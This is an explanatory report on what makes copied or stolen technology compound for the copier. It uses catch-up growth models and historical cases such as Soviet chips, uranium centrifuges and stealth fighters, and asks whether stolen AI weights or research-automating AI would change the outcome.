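# What decides whether copied technology compounds, and whether AI that does research changes the answer

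## What does it mean for copied technology to compound?

States and firms have long copied technology that others developed. They buy licences, hire engineers away, take rival products apart to see how they work, and sometimes steal. In this report, the *originator* is the party that developed a technology, and the *copier* is the party that takes or reproduces it, lawfully or not. Copiers differ greatly in what they can do a decade later.

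The South Korean steelmaker Posco opened its first works in the early 1970s with Japanese technology and a lot of Japanese help. Some decades later, it had 400 engineers developing a new smelting process to replace the blast furnace. The example comes from the economist Martin Bell's *Innovation Capabilities and Directions of Development* (2009). By contrast, Soviet engineers at Zelenograd, a microelectronics centre outside Moscow, reverse-engineered American chips, and Soviet chips always lagged behind. An article in Big Think attributes much of the lag to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a new chip doubles about every two years. By the time a copy worked, the Americans were making something better, and the quickest way to catch up was to copy that too.

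A copied technology *compounds* if it raises the copier's own later rate of improvement, so that the gain grows instead of fading. A copier that can advance only by copying the originator's next version is *dependent*. Most copiers are somewhere in between, and counting their innovations doesn't help much to show where. The OECD's Oslo Manual, a guide for innovation surveys that Bell largely follows, counts a product as an innovation if it is new to the firm that introduces it, even when other firms already make it. So a firm's first copy counts as an innovation whether or not it leads to later improvements.

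### Improving faster and catching up

Compounding concerns how fast the copier improves, which people often confuse with whether the copier catches up with the originator.

Some invented numbers make the difference visible. An originator's technology stands at 100 and improves by 10% a year. A copier stands at 50 and improves by 4% a year. A successful copy lifts the copier to 100 overnight. Ten years later the originator has reached 259, and the copier's position depends on what it did with the copy:

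| What the copier does | Its level after ten years | Share of the originator's level |
|---|---|---|
| Never copies, improves 4% a year | 74 | 29% |
| Copies once, still improves 4% a year | 148 | 57% |
| Copies once, then improves 7% a year | 197 | 76% |
| Copies every second year, improves nothing itself | 214, just before the next copy | 83% |

The copy compounded only for the copier whose annual improvement rose from 4% to 7%. Over the decade, its advantage over never having copied grew from a factor of 2 to about 2.7. It still fell from parity with the originator to 76% of the originator's level, because the originator improves at 10% a year. The copier that only copies ends the decade closer to the originator but depends wholly on it. If there were no more originals to copy, say because the originator tightened its security, that copier would stop improving, while the one that compounded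 its copy would continue at 7% a year.

So the size of the gap between copier and originator is weak evidence of whether copying has compounded. The gap can also close for reasons unrelated to the copier, such as the originator slowing down. For some purposes, depending on the originator is good enough. A government that wants a working weapon this year may not much care who designs the next one.

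### The parts of a technology

"Technology" in these discussions covers at least five different things, and a copier can have some of them without the others.

In a bakery, the loaf is the object and the recipe is the written design. The baker also knows by touch when the dough is ready but may be unable to explain how. This is unwritten skill, or *tacit knowledge*. The ovens, trained staff and reliable flour supplier make up the production base. The ability to design a successor is the ability to work out the next bread that customers will want.

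Copied technology is worth more to a copier who can work out how it was made. For example, a trained baker who steals a loaf of bread could make a fair guess at the recipe from its crust and crumb, while a thief who can't bake gets only the loaf.

Economists who study how technology moves between countries make similar distinctions. *Technology Transfer Issues and a New Technology Transfer Model* (Choi, 2009) lists material transfer, design transfer and capacity transfer among the standard models. These correspond roughly to the loaf, the recipe and the ability to devise new breads. Bell instead distinguishes *production capability*, which a firm needs to keep making goods with the technology it has, from *innovation capability*, which it needs to change that technology or create a new one. Both consist of equipment, knowledge, people's skills and organisation, but of different kinds. For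 example, the equipment for production includes machine tools, while the equipment for innovation includes pilot plants.

This matters because a copier can have the plant, the manuals and a workforce with all the unwritten skill of running them, and still depend on others to design what comes next. But Bell stresses that much innovation happens outside research laboratories, among the engineers and shop-floor staff who keep adjusting equipment already in use, and that their skills are often hard to tell apart from ordinary production skills. A copier that runs a plant for long enough may start improving it without setting up a research department.

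In the historical cases, five factors repeatedly affect whether a copier gets that far. The faster the *frontier* (the best technology in use anywhere at a given time) moves, the sooner a copy loses its value. A copier that already does related research is better able to recognise, understand and apply what it takes, an ability economists call *absorptive capacity*. The larger the share of a technology that nobody wrote down, the less a copier gains from a stolen object or document. Software, parts and training that depend on the original's design can commit the copier to that design (*compatibility lock-in*). Copying can also displace, or *crowd out*, the copier's own research.

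### What there is to copy in AI

The same questions now come up for artificial intelligence, where the parts have different names.

A trained AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called *weights*, which are set during training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run and modify the model. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who heads a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, said that the file for a leading model is several terabytes, which makes it difficult but possible to steal. She added that a thief would get the model's capabilities without the expert team, the months of research, or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, makes the same point. But a thief who skips the research also misses whatever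 the originator's staff learned by doing it.

*Compute* is the computing power available for training models, running them and testing ideas. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes it in physical terms as specialised chips plus the data centres and electricity that run them. Compute is most or all of AI's production base, and it can't be stolen by copying files. Toner notes that stolen chip designs are of limited use without access to leading-edge factories, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, runs the great majority of those.

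*Algorithmic insights* are the techniques and design know-how that developers use to build and improve models, as distinct from any one model. They include the written design and much of the unwritten skill. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that these insights vary widely in size. Some fit into a few sentences and could leak through an overheard phone call. Others are training systems with tens of thousands of lines of code, and some exist only as experts' tacit knowledge. Their value can last from weeks to years, depending on how soon someone else finds the same thing or something better.

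Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also compare what each kind of theft is worth. Stolen weights give the thief a working capability at once. A stolen insight gives nothing that runs, but the thief can apply it to one generation of models after another. For an ordinary AI model, then, the insights look likelier to compound than the weights do. (The two overlap a little, since someone who has the weights can read some of the originator's techniques off them.)

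*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller versions that cost less to run. A rival can also sign up as a customer, ask the model large numbers of questions and train on the answers, usually in breach of the terms of service. This does not give the rival the model's weights. According to Toner, distillation is one step in a larger training process and lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of building its own model, but not "steal" a model wholesale.

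### Why weights are an unusual object

Two properties set weights apart from the things that copiers took in the past.

Anyone who holds a file of model weights can copy it perfectly, which removes most of the trouble that copiers used to have in reproducing the object. A reverse-engineered chip, by contrast, is an approximation that somebody has to manufacture and could easily get wrong. A copied model performs as the original did if the thief runs it in the same way, and the thief can run as many instances at once as the available compute allows.

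The other, newer property is that some models can do part of the work of developing AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide that work into choosing research ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Automation can be slight, as when a researcher asks a model for hypotheses, or complete, with teams of AI systems carrying out every stage. *Research-automating AI* means AI that can do much or all of this work. The leading companies increasingly rely on their own models for this work, and each model that helps with research speeds up work on the next.

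Someone who steals an ordinary technology gets the object but has to find the ability to design a successor somewhere else. With AI that automates research, one file may contain a good part of both.

It is not yet clear whether AI that does research changes the answer. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's protocol for managing severe risks from its models, describes two levels of capability. At the lower level, AI has substantially accelerated AI development. Google expects this acceleration to come from whole systems of models built into the company's workflows, so it thinks the weights alone would be less useful to a thief. At the higher level, a model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google warns that unrestricted access to such a model could let someone reach much more powerful AI in a short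 time, provided they have adequate computing resources, which is a large condition. Chan and colleagues likewise expect that shortages of compute, and the difficulty of fitting AI into real research work, could dampen any acceleration.

A thief that improves faster with a stolen AI may still not catch up with the originator, which has the same AI and had it first. If the model raises the thief's rate of improvement, it presumably raises the originator's too, perhaps by more. The thief could then fall further behind every year, even if it gets more compounding from the theft than any previous copier did.

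### What past cases can and cannot settle

The historical record is the best evidence there is on what makes copying compound, and it has some serious weaknesses.

One is the small number of cases. Even if each of the five factors could only be high or low, there would be 32 possible combinations. The well-documented cases cover too few of them for anyone to hold four factors fixed and watch the fifth vary. Causes are hard to separate even within a single case, such as Soviet chips. Besides Moore's Law, Big Think gives two other reasons for the Soviet lag. The CIA made sure that many of the American chips reaching Zelenograd were faulty, and, as the historian Chris Miller points out in the article, American chipmakers had a vast civilian market to sell to. All of these may have mattered, but there is no comparable case without the sabotage to show how much each one did.

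The cases are also a skewed sample. Copiers tend to go after technologies they badly want and can't yet make, and historians mostly write about the dramatic cases. Secrecy skews the sample further, since a theft that worked well may never come to light, and one that led nowhere may leave no trace. Toner recounts that in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. The press report Toner cites dates from 2024, and older cases often took far longer to surface.

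A small, lopsided set of cases can still show a mechanism step by step: what the copier got, which part was missing, how long it took to supply that part, and what the originator had done in the meantime. A single clear success would also disprove the claim that stolen technology never leads anywhere. But if copying compounded in half of the cases we know about, we would still know very little about the odds in the next one.

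The record is even thinner for AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. The older cases also have a gap that more archival work won't fill, because none of the objects that copiers took could do research.

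## How quickly does a copy lose its value when the frontier keeps moving?

A country that is far behind can borrow techniques that others have already worked out, so for a while it can improve faster than the leader. The further behind it is, the more it can borrow. Economists call this the advantage of backwardness. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, trace the idea to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, thought Marx was only half right that an industrially advanced country shows a less developed one its future. Countries that industrialised late often did so differently, including in how fast they grew.

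The advantage of copying shrinks as the copier closes the gap, because there is less left to borrow. Meanwhile, the originator keeps adding new things to copy. Where the copier ends up depends on the balance between these two effects, and can be worked out with simple algebra.

### The catch-up model

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, set out a basic model of how a copier follows a moving frontier. *T* is the level of technology that everyone would have if new techniques spread instantly, and *A* is the level actually in use. The copier closes the gap between them at a rate *c*, which is higher where people are better educated. Their evidence was that better-educated American farmers took up new techniques sooner.

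Benhabib and Spiegel's version adds the copier's own research, which raises *A* at a rate *r* even if there is nobody to copy. Together:

dA/dt = c(T − A) + rA

The left side is how fast the copier's technology improves. On the right, c(T − A) is what the copier learns from the originator and rA is what it works out for itself. The frontier T grows at rate g. The equation applies as long as the copier is below the frontier.

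To find where the copier ends up, divide both sides by *A*. Its growth rate is then c(T/A − 1) + r. If the copier is far behind, T/A is large, so it grows faster than the frontier and the gap narrows. As the gap narrows, the copier slows down. The gap stops changing when the copier grows exactly as fast as the frontier:

c(T/A − 1) + r = g

Rearranging gives the copier's long-run share of the frontier:

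A/T = c/(c + g − r)

This formula applies only when *r* is at or below *g*. If the two are equal, the share is 1 and the copier catches up with the originator. If *r* is larger, the copier overtakes the originator and has nothing left to copy.

Unless it takes the lead, any copier with some ability to learn eventually improves at the same rate as the frontier. Its skill determines only how far behind it stays. Dependence is therefore hard to spot from outside, because a copier that does no research can grow as fast as the originator for decades.

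The equation also gives how quickly a copier returns to its long-run share after something moves it away. The gap shrinks at the rate c + g − r, so it halves every 0.69/(c + g − r) years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2).

### A slow frontier and a fast one

Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 0.2, so the copier closes roughly a fifth of the gap each year, and that it does no research of its own, so *r* is 0. The rates are continuous, so a *g* of 0.35 means a doubling about every two years.

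| | Slow frontier (g = 0.02) | Fast frontier (g = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the frontier to double | 35 years | 2 years |
| Copier's long-run share of the frontier | 91% | 36% |
| Copier's lag behind the frontier | 4.8 years | 2.9 years |
| Time for a single theft to lose half its advantage | 3.2 years | 1.3 years |

A copier's lag is the time since the frontier was at the copier's current level. A copier behind a fast frontier is much further behind in level than one behind a slow frontier, but fewer years behind. It closes a fifth of whatever gap there is, and a fast frontier keeps the gap large, so the copier also improves very quickly. A copier "only three years behind" could be at 94% of the frontier's level or at 35%, depending on how fast the frontier moves in its field.

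(Nelson and Phelps had first tried a simpler model in which practice trails the frontier by a fixed number of years. They found it unreasonable that the lag should be the same however profitable the unused techniques were.)

Suppose the copier steals the originator's best technology and jumps to the frontier. It gains 9 percentage points behind the slow frontier and 64 behind the fast one. This larger initial gain may be part of why copiers keep stealing in fast-moving fields. But five years later, the copier behind the fast frontier is at 40% of the frontier, and it would have been at 36% without the theft.

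The gain from a single theft shrinks over time because the frontier moves on and because the copier would have learned some of what it stole anyway. In the earlier invented example, where the originator improved by 10% a year, the copier that copied once stayed twice as advanced as if it had never copied, because it had no other way to learn from the originator (its *c* was zero). A copier that is better at learning from the originator therefore gets less lasting benefit from a single theft.

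### What a theft has to change

The gain from a theft fades if the theft raises only *A*, but raising *c* or *r* increases the copier's long-run share of the frontier. With the fast frontier, raising *c* from 0.2 to 0.3 lifts that share from 36% to 46%, while raising *r* from 0 to 0.1 instead brings it to 44%.

These gains last as long as *c* and *r* stay elevated, which the model assumes. But real know-how can also go out of date. A stolen design method might help the copier's engineers with one generation of products and be useless for the next, in which case the gain would fade too.

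A gain in *c* is also easier to lose than a gain in *r*. A copier may have a high *c* because it has a steady supply of stolen designs, which better security can cut off. If it has no other source and no research of its own, it then stops improving, as in the earlier example, and its share halves every two years behind the fast frontier. A gain in *r* would survive the cut-off, so it is closer to compounding.

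### Copiers that are too far behind

In the model so far, even a hopeless copier gets pulled along. Benhabib and Spiegel also tried a harsher version, in which learning gets harder with distance, perhaps because the newest technology doesn't suit a country with very different equipment and skills. It multiplies the learning term by A/T:

dA/dt = c(A/T)(T − A) + rA

The copier's long-run share is now (c + r − g)/c if c + r is greater than g. If c + r is smaller, the share falls towards zero.

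For the slow frontier this hardly matters, since the copier settles at 90% instead of 91%. For the fast frontier it matters a lot, because *c* + *r* is only 0.2 and *g* is 0.35. Ten years after a theft that put it level with the originator, the copier would be at 11% of the frontier and still falling. In the gentler version it would be at 37%.

Benhabib and Spiegel compared the two versions using data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. They measured technology by total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and let *c* and *r* depend on schooling. The harsher version fitted better. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to avoid falling further behind the United States. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 did fall further behind over the next 35 years. Benhabib and Spiegel don't present this as a formal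 test, and it is a weak one because they estimated the threshold from the same countries' records. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years, and only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

Stoellinger (2023) ran a related regression and found two thresholds, which divide countries into those that innovate, those that imitate and those that stagnate.

These results describe whole economies, and anyone trying to copy a computer chip would have far more than two years of schooling, so the numbers don't transfer to the copying of a single technology. But the condition that c + r must exceed *g* might still apply if learning gets harder with distance, and a faster frontier makes that condition harder to meet.

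### Soviet copies of Western chips

The Soviet engineers who copied American chips at Zelenograd were following a very fast-moving frontier. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a secret assessment that the agency later released, compares when each side first delivered equivalent products and puts the Soviet lag at four to six years in microprocessors and three to five in memory chips. The CIA could date both the copy and the American original for nine Soviet microprocessors. The copies came three to seven years after the originals, about five on average.

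If chips double in capability every two years, Soviet chips that were four to six years behind had between an eighth and a quarter of the capability of American ones. In the gentler model, with no Soviet research, that corresponds to a *c* of between 0.05 and 0.11.

This doesn't test the model much, because some value of *c* will fit any steady lag. A better test is whether the lag stayed steady, as it should in the gentler version, or kept growing, as it should in the harsher one. The CIA's dates don't settle this. The four copies that appeared by 1979 were three to five years late, and the five from 1981 to 1983 were four to seven years late. But the first microprocessor dates only from 1971, so the longest possible lag was shorter for the earlier copies. The CIA also forecast that the American lead would grow by another one to three years by 1986, which would favour the harsher version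 if the forecast proved right.

The CIA's figures show that similar gaps in performance can correspond to very different lags in years. In the early 1980s, the newest Soviet memory chips held a quarter as much data as the newest American and Japanese ones. The best tape drives in the Soviet bloc stored about a quarter as much data per inch of tape as drives in American use. The chips were three to five years behind, while the tape drives were 18 years behind because tape had improved much more slowly.

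The CIA estimated that a Soviet team with the original in hand needed one to four years to reverse-engineer a microprocessor, whereas the model's single theft puts the copier at the frontier immediately. If the frontier doubles every two years, the copy would be at 71% of the frontier when it first worked if it took one year, and 25% if it took four, before anyone had tried to mass-produce it. By contrast, even a novice could copy a program immediately.

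Buying a whole factory did not solve the problem either. In the 1970s the Soviets bought a plant from a Japanese firm to make plated-wire memory, which stores data in wires coated with a magnetic film, along with enough documentation to build more plants. The Japanese handed over the Yerevan plant in December 1976, the same year the firm itself gave up plated-wire memory. The plant was supposed to make 120 million bits of memory a year but made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, reportedly because Soviet metals were poor. The CIA thought buying more complete plants or detailed production know-how would narrow particular gaps "at least temporarily".

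Besides the speed of the frontier, the CIA blames central planning, secrecy between institutes, production quotas that managers met by sacrificing quality, and a lack of rewards for taking risks. In the model, all of these would lower *c*, which reduces the copier's share as a high *g* does. Soviet copies of IBM's mainframes came seven to eight years after the originals, a longer lag than for the chips, though both were in computing.

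The estimates are rough. The CIA thought counting quality and production volume would add at least several years to the American lead. A 1983 estimate in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* puts Soviet military technology about five years behind the West in general, but up to 15 years behind the United States in some areas of computing.

### How much cheaper is it to copy?

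The model does not include the cost of learning from the originator. In 1981, Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner tried to measure this cost among American firms that lawfully imitated one another's products. Their data covered 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Rivals had already imitated 34, and the innovating firms estimated the cost for the other 14.

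Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that, on average, imitation cost 65% as much as the original innovation and took 70% as long. The cost includes everything up to launch, from applied research to factory equipment and the start of marketing.

The typical imitator saved about a third of what the innovator had spent. But for about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the innovation, and for about one in seven it cost at least as much. Often this was because the innovator had specialised know-how, built up through experience, that its patents didn't disclose. With a new airliner, for example, an imitator may need as much money and time as the first firm did (Scherer 2015). Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that much of the variation in imitation cost depends on the share of the original cost that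 went on research. Presumably that is because research is the part an imitator can most easily skip.

When the frontier moves fast, the time it takes to make a copy matters more than the money. Suppose a product takes five years to develop, and a rival starts copying it at launch and needs 70% as long, or three and a half years. With the slow frontier from the example, the finished copy is 93% as good as the current best. With the fast one, it is only 29% as good, though the rival has paid about two-thirds of the original cost.

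A thief should be able to imitate faster and at lower cost than Mansfield found, because someone with the originator's notes can avoid dead ends that a lawful imitator has to explore. The thief will still need the pilot plant and the factory. But Mansfield's sample came from major American firms in the same industries as the innovators, and a copier with less experienced engineers might well have found imitation slower and more expensive.

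### When further progress matters little

So far, we have measured a copy's value by its level as a share of the frontier. But for many purposes, the technology only has to be good enough for the job.

A copy that is good enough for a job can keep its value for a long time, however fast the frontier moves. Soviet electronic components were less reliable than American ones, so the Soviets put three computers on each intercontinental missile for safety, while the Americans used one on their Minuteman and MX missiles. Individual Soviet computers failed in flight tests, but the CIA knew of no test that had failed because of the onboard system as a whole. Plated-wire memory also remained useful after the Japanese firm dropped it, because it withstood radiation and kept its data without power. In 1982 it was the main memory in nine of 17 listed computer systems that NASA was using in space.

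Other jobs require a level of performance that the copier can't reach, or that rises as the opponent's technology improves. Ballistic missile defence needed very fast computers, and the CIA expected the Soviet lag in computing to constrain Soviet efforts to build it.

The model also takes the frontier's speed, *g*, as given, which is one reason Nelson and Phelps called their own models "partial" and "excessively simple". Copying could lower *g* by reducing the profits that pay for the originator's research, or raise it by pushing the originator to work harder to stay ahead. Benhabib and Spiegel argue that imitating must have some cost, and innovating some advantage, or firms would just wait for others to innovate.

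Treating *c* as a fixed number is perhaps the largest simplification. Nelson and Phelps made it depend on general education, which may be reasonable for farmers choosing among new techniques that others have tested and explained. But a team with a stolen microprocessor and no explanation of how it works needs much more specialised skills.

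## Must the copier already be able to do the research?

During the Second World War, Britain gave the United States its plans for a jet engine. The American engineers were capable and Britain wanted them to succeed, but redrawing the plans to suit American practice still took ten months. The example comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, and Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen (2000) retell it in *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D* to explain why they tried to measure how much a country's own research and development (R&D) helps it learn from others.

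The idea that research has "two faces" comes from Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal. Economists had usually thought of research as producing new information, which others might then pick up for free. In *Innovation and Learning* (1989), Cohen and Levinthal argued that firms also do research to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. If so, a firm that gives up research because it can copy its rivals' results will gradually get worse at copying them.

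So in the catch-up model, research raises both *c*, the rate at which the copier learns from the originator, and *r*, the copier's own rate of improvement.

### Why research helps a copier learn

*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) begins its argument with individuals, who learn new things by linking them to what they already know. In one experiment, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who had never programmed, partly because they better understood the concepts. An engineer who has designed chips should have a similar advantage with a stolen chip design. The prior knowledge must be related, so a brilliant chemist might learn little from the same design.

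Organisations must also get knowledge to the people who can use it. Firms often rely on a few "gatekeepers", who follow outside work and translate it for their colleagues, but the colleagues need enough background to understand the translation. When a field is changing quickly, it's hard to predict who will find a given piece of news useful, so it works better to let many people see what comes in. A state that steals designs will presumably find this awkward, since it will want as few people as possible to know what it has.

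A copier could hire people who already have the skills, but Cohen and Levinthal think this works only up to a point, because newcomers need a long time to learn the firm's equipment, routines and particular problems. They also note that production experience builds absorptive capacity, which fits Bell's point about engineers on the shop floor. But a workforce that only improves at what it already does may become less able to recognise anything new.

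Learning is also cumulative, because what a firm learns this year makes it easier to learn more next year. A firm that stops investing has more to learn if it ever wants to return, and it loses the expertise it needs to judge whether returning is worthwhile. In a fast-moving field, even a sensible firm that stops investing may never again be able to use new outside knowledge, however valuable, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout".

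Lockout would lower a copier's *c*. With the fast frontier in the earlier example, a drop in *c* from 0.2 to 0.1 would cut the copier's long-run share from 36% to 22%, even if the originals were as easy to steal as before.

Cohen and Levinthal tested their theory on 1,719 business units of American manufacturing firms, using research spending from 1975 to 1977 and a survey of R&D managers. If firms do research partly to learn, they should do more of it where useful outside knowledge is harder to absorb. Basic science is usually harder to absorb than applied science because it is not tailored to a firm's needs. As predicted, firms did more research in industries where basic science was more relevant, and the relevance of applied science had no such effect. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms even seemed to do more research where rivals could more easily pick up the results.

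That evidence about how firms behave fits the theory well, but it does not show that firms that did more research were better at copying.

### A test across countries and industries

Griffith and colleagues looked at the results of learning instead, by comparing productivity in manufacturing industries across 12 rich countries between 1970 and 1992. For each industry and year, they treated the country with the highest total factor productivity (TFP) as the frontier and used the other countries' distance from it to measure how much they could still learn.

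They then asked whether research did more for productivity growth in industries that were further behind. Distance should matter only if research helps an industry learn as well as make discoveries, because an industry with more left to learn would then gain more from the same effort. They allowed every industry in every country to have its own underlying growth rate, so the result does not just reflect, say, German chemicals always having done well.

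Research spending raised productivity growth more in industries further from the frontier. When an industry at the frontier raised its research spending by one percentage point of value added, its annual TFP growth rose by an estimated 0.41 percentage points. In Finland, where manufacturing averaged 52% of the frontier's productivity, the estimated gain was 0.95 points, more than half of it from faster learning. The effects were also much larger far from the frontier in an analysis that let the effect of research differ freely between industries.

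These estimates also give a rough idea of how much research raises *c*. In a version that leaves out education, an industry that did no research would still close about 7% of its gap each year, compared with about 12% for one that spent 5% of its value added on research.

When Griffith and colleagues added the share of the population with higher education to their analysis, learning with neither research nor education became too small to distinguish from zero. Industries that did no research may have been learning through their country's graduates. The version of the study published in 2004 also found that research and education both mattered, while trade mattered little.

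Very similar data have also produced contrary evidence. *Frontier Technology, Absorptive Capacity and Distance* (Kneller, 2002) studied nine manufacturing industries in 12 rich countries from 1972 to 1992 and found that research raised productivity but didn't help technology move between countries. *Absorptive Capacity and Frontier Technology* (Kneller and Stevens, 2003) found that countries with better-educated workforces used frontier technology more efficiently. So the case for education looks stronger than the case for research, at least among rich countries. All these studies infer copying from productivity, which can also catch up for other reasons.

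If learning depends on skill, backwardness can be a handicap as well as an advantage. Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, point out that a laggard with little absorptive capacity may be unable to use new knowledge, and so fall further behind as the frontier advances. The harsher version of the catch-up model works this way, and this mechanism would fit the finding that East German industrial espionage brought the largest gains in sectors already near the frontier.

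### Three states with related centrifuges

The spread of uranium centrifuges allows a rough comparison of copiers with different skills, because Pakistan, Iran and Libya all used related designs and some of the same suppliers. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate the lighter atoms needed for reactor fuel or bombs from the heavier ones. Each machine separates them only slightly, so plants link hundreds or thousands into "cascades". The rotors turn so fast that a small flaw can destroy them.

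In the early 1970s, the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German uranium enrichment company. At the end of 1975, he returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and knowledge of Urenco's suppliers. The country already had foreign-trained nuclear scientists, and it bought much of the equipment in Europe, where export controls were still loose. By the mid-1980s it could make weapons-grade uranium, and it moved on from its first centrifuge, the P-1, to better ones.

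Khan's network later sold the technology to others. In 1987, Iran bought P-1 drawings and sample parts, and in the mid-1990s it bought parts for about 500 more machines, many of them second-hand. Iran didn't produce low-enriched uranium in a cascade of 164 machines until 2006, 19 years after the first purchase. But it then developed several more powerful centrifuges, some with carbon-fibre rotors, which looks like compounding.

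Libya tried to buy nearly everything. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more, and it later ordered 10,000 of a more advanced model. By 2002 it had put together one cascade of nine machines. It gave up the programme in December 2003, soon after Western governments intercepted a shipment of parts. Libya told inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had never put uranium through its centrifuges.

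Pakistan had the strongest technical base of the three when it started, and Libya the weakest, so the results match their skill. But much else differed. Pakistan had Khan, who had seen the originals in use, while his customers got drawings and leftover parts. It also had help from China on nuclear weapons. Iran began in the middle of a war with Iraq, faced tighter export controls and suspended enrichment for a time under diplomatic pressure. Libya stopped after six years without a working cascade, but Iran didn't have one six years after its first purchase either, so we can't tell whether Libya would eventually have built one.

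All three were also copying something that aged slowly. A centrifuge designed in the 1970s can still enrich uranium for a bomb, so Iran could spend 19 years learning and still end up with a useful machine. A chip that took 19 years to copy would be obsolete.

### When copying takes as much skill as inventing

The skill a copier needs also depends on what it is copying. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that advanced weapons have become so complex that only a state with most of the originator's skills can copy them.

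A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Parts can interfere with one another, and the number of pairs that might clash grows much faster than the number of parts. Five hundred parts make about 125,000 pairs, and 300,000 make about 45 billion. Most pairs never affect each other, but somebody has to find the ones that do. The F-22, an American stealth fighter, also has 1.7 million lines of software, compared with 1,000 in the F-4 of 1958.

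A copier of such an aircraft will make small changes because its materials, machine tools and suppliers are different. Any of these changes can cause a problem that the originator never had. To find and fix it, the copier needs wind tunnels, test pilots, radar ranges and engineers who have solved similar problems. That is most of what it would need to design an aircraft itself.

The skills have also become more specialised. In the First World War, car makers could switch to making aircraft and tanks with the machines and know-how they had. Rolls-Royce was delivering an excellent aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. By contrast, three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's low visibility to radar. Few makers of civilian goods need to work to that standard.

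Missing equipment can stop a copier too. A spy ring run by John Walker, a US Navy officer, helped the Soviet Union learn how the Americans made their quiet submarine propellers. But Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them, so the Soviets illegally bought suitable machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company. A copier can therefore sometimes buy or smuggle what it lacks, at least if it knows exactly what that is.

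Gilli and Gilli also compare Japan with its earlier self. In 1905 the Japanese navy mostly used British-built warships, and by 1912–13 Japan had commissioned two battleships that were faster and larger than their British counterparts. In the 1980s and 1990s, Japan was a leader in high technology and had worked with the Americans on weapons for decades. Yet its F-2 fighter, based on the American F-16, was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much. (Japan built fewer than 100 of them, which must explain some of the cost.)

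### The Dreadnought and the stealth fighter

Their main comparison is between Germany before the First World War and China after the Cold War. In 1906, Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and with so many big guns that it made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building modern warships. Its navy had also known since 1903 that such ships were coming but kept to older designs until late 1905, and its chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had obstructed German research on turbines.

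Germany caught up in three to five years anyway. By 1910–11 even German firms without foreign partners were making modern turbines, some better than the British ones. The steelmaker Krupp produced six-inch armour about as effective as eight-inch British armour, and the German chemical industry supplied better propellant for the guns. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, by Gilli and Gilli's count, the two fleets were about equally accurate.

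China started work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s and had far greater advantages than imperial Germany. Its economy grew by 3,092% between 1991 and 2017, against 88% for Germany between 1890 and 1916. Its military spending rose from $23 billion to $228 billion a year. It had foreign investment, joint ventures with Western companies and a very large programme of industrial and cyber espionage. Gilli and Gilli conclude that twenty years later its J-20 fighter was still inferior to the F-22.

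If imitation had become easier, as many scholars of international relations assumed, China should have caught up faster than Germany did. The comparison is good evidence against that assumption, but weaker evidence that complexity made the difference. Gilli and Gilli describe both countries as starting with low absorptive capacity, since Germany lagged in battleships and China could make only old Soviet aircraft designs. But Germany had some of the best steel and chemical companies in the world and used them to build its battleships. It lacked practice at building battleships more than it lacked the ability to do research. China in the 1990s was much further from the frontier in nearly everything that goes into a fighter. Germany may therefore have caught up faster partly because it was better equipped to copy, and not only because battleships were simpler than modern fighters.

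The outcomes are also hard to compare. German battleships fought British ones, but the J-20 has never fought an F-22, so outsiders can only judge it by what they can learn about a secret aircraft.

### Objections, and China since 2019

The political scientist Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article, and Gilli and Gilli replied, in Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019), *Correspondence*. Gilli and Gilli quote work from before the article in which Horowitz took a different view. He wrote that copying specific technologies is not difficult, and warned that military technology could become more "lootable" as it draws more on the commercial sector. Gilli and Gilli answer that commercial parts are the easier portion of a modern weapon, that the copier still has to make them work together, and that stealth and some other essential technologies have few commercial uses.

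Gilli and Gilli's argument may hold for fighters and submarines but apply much less to simpler weapons. They studied the stealth fighter, one of the most complex weapons there is. A small drone made mostly of commercial parts has far fewer ways to fail.

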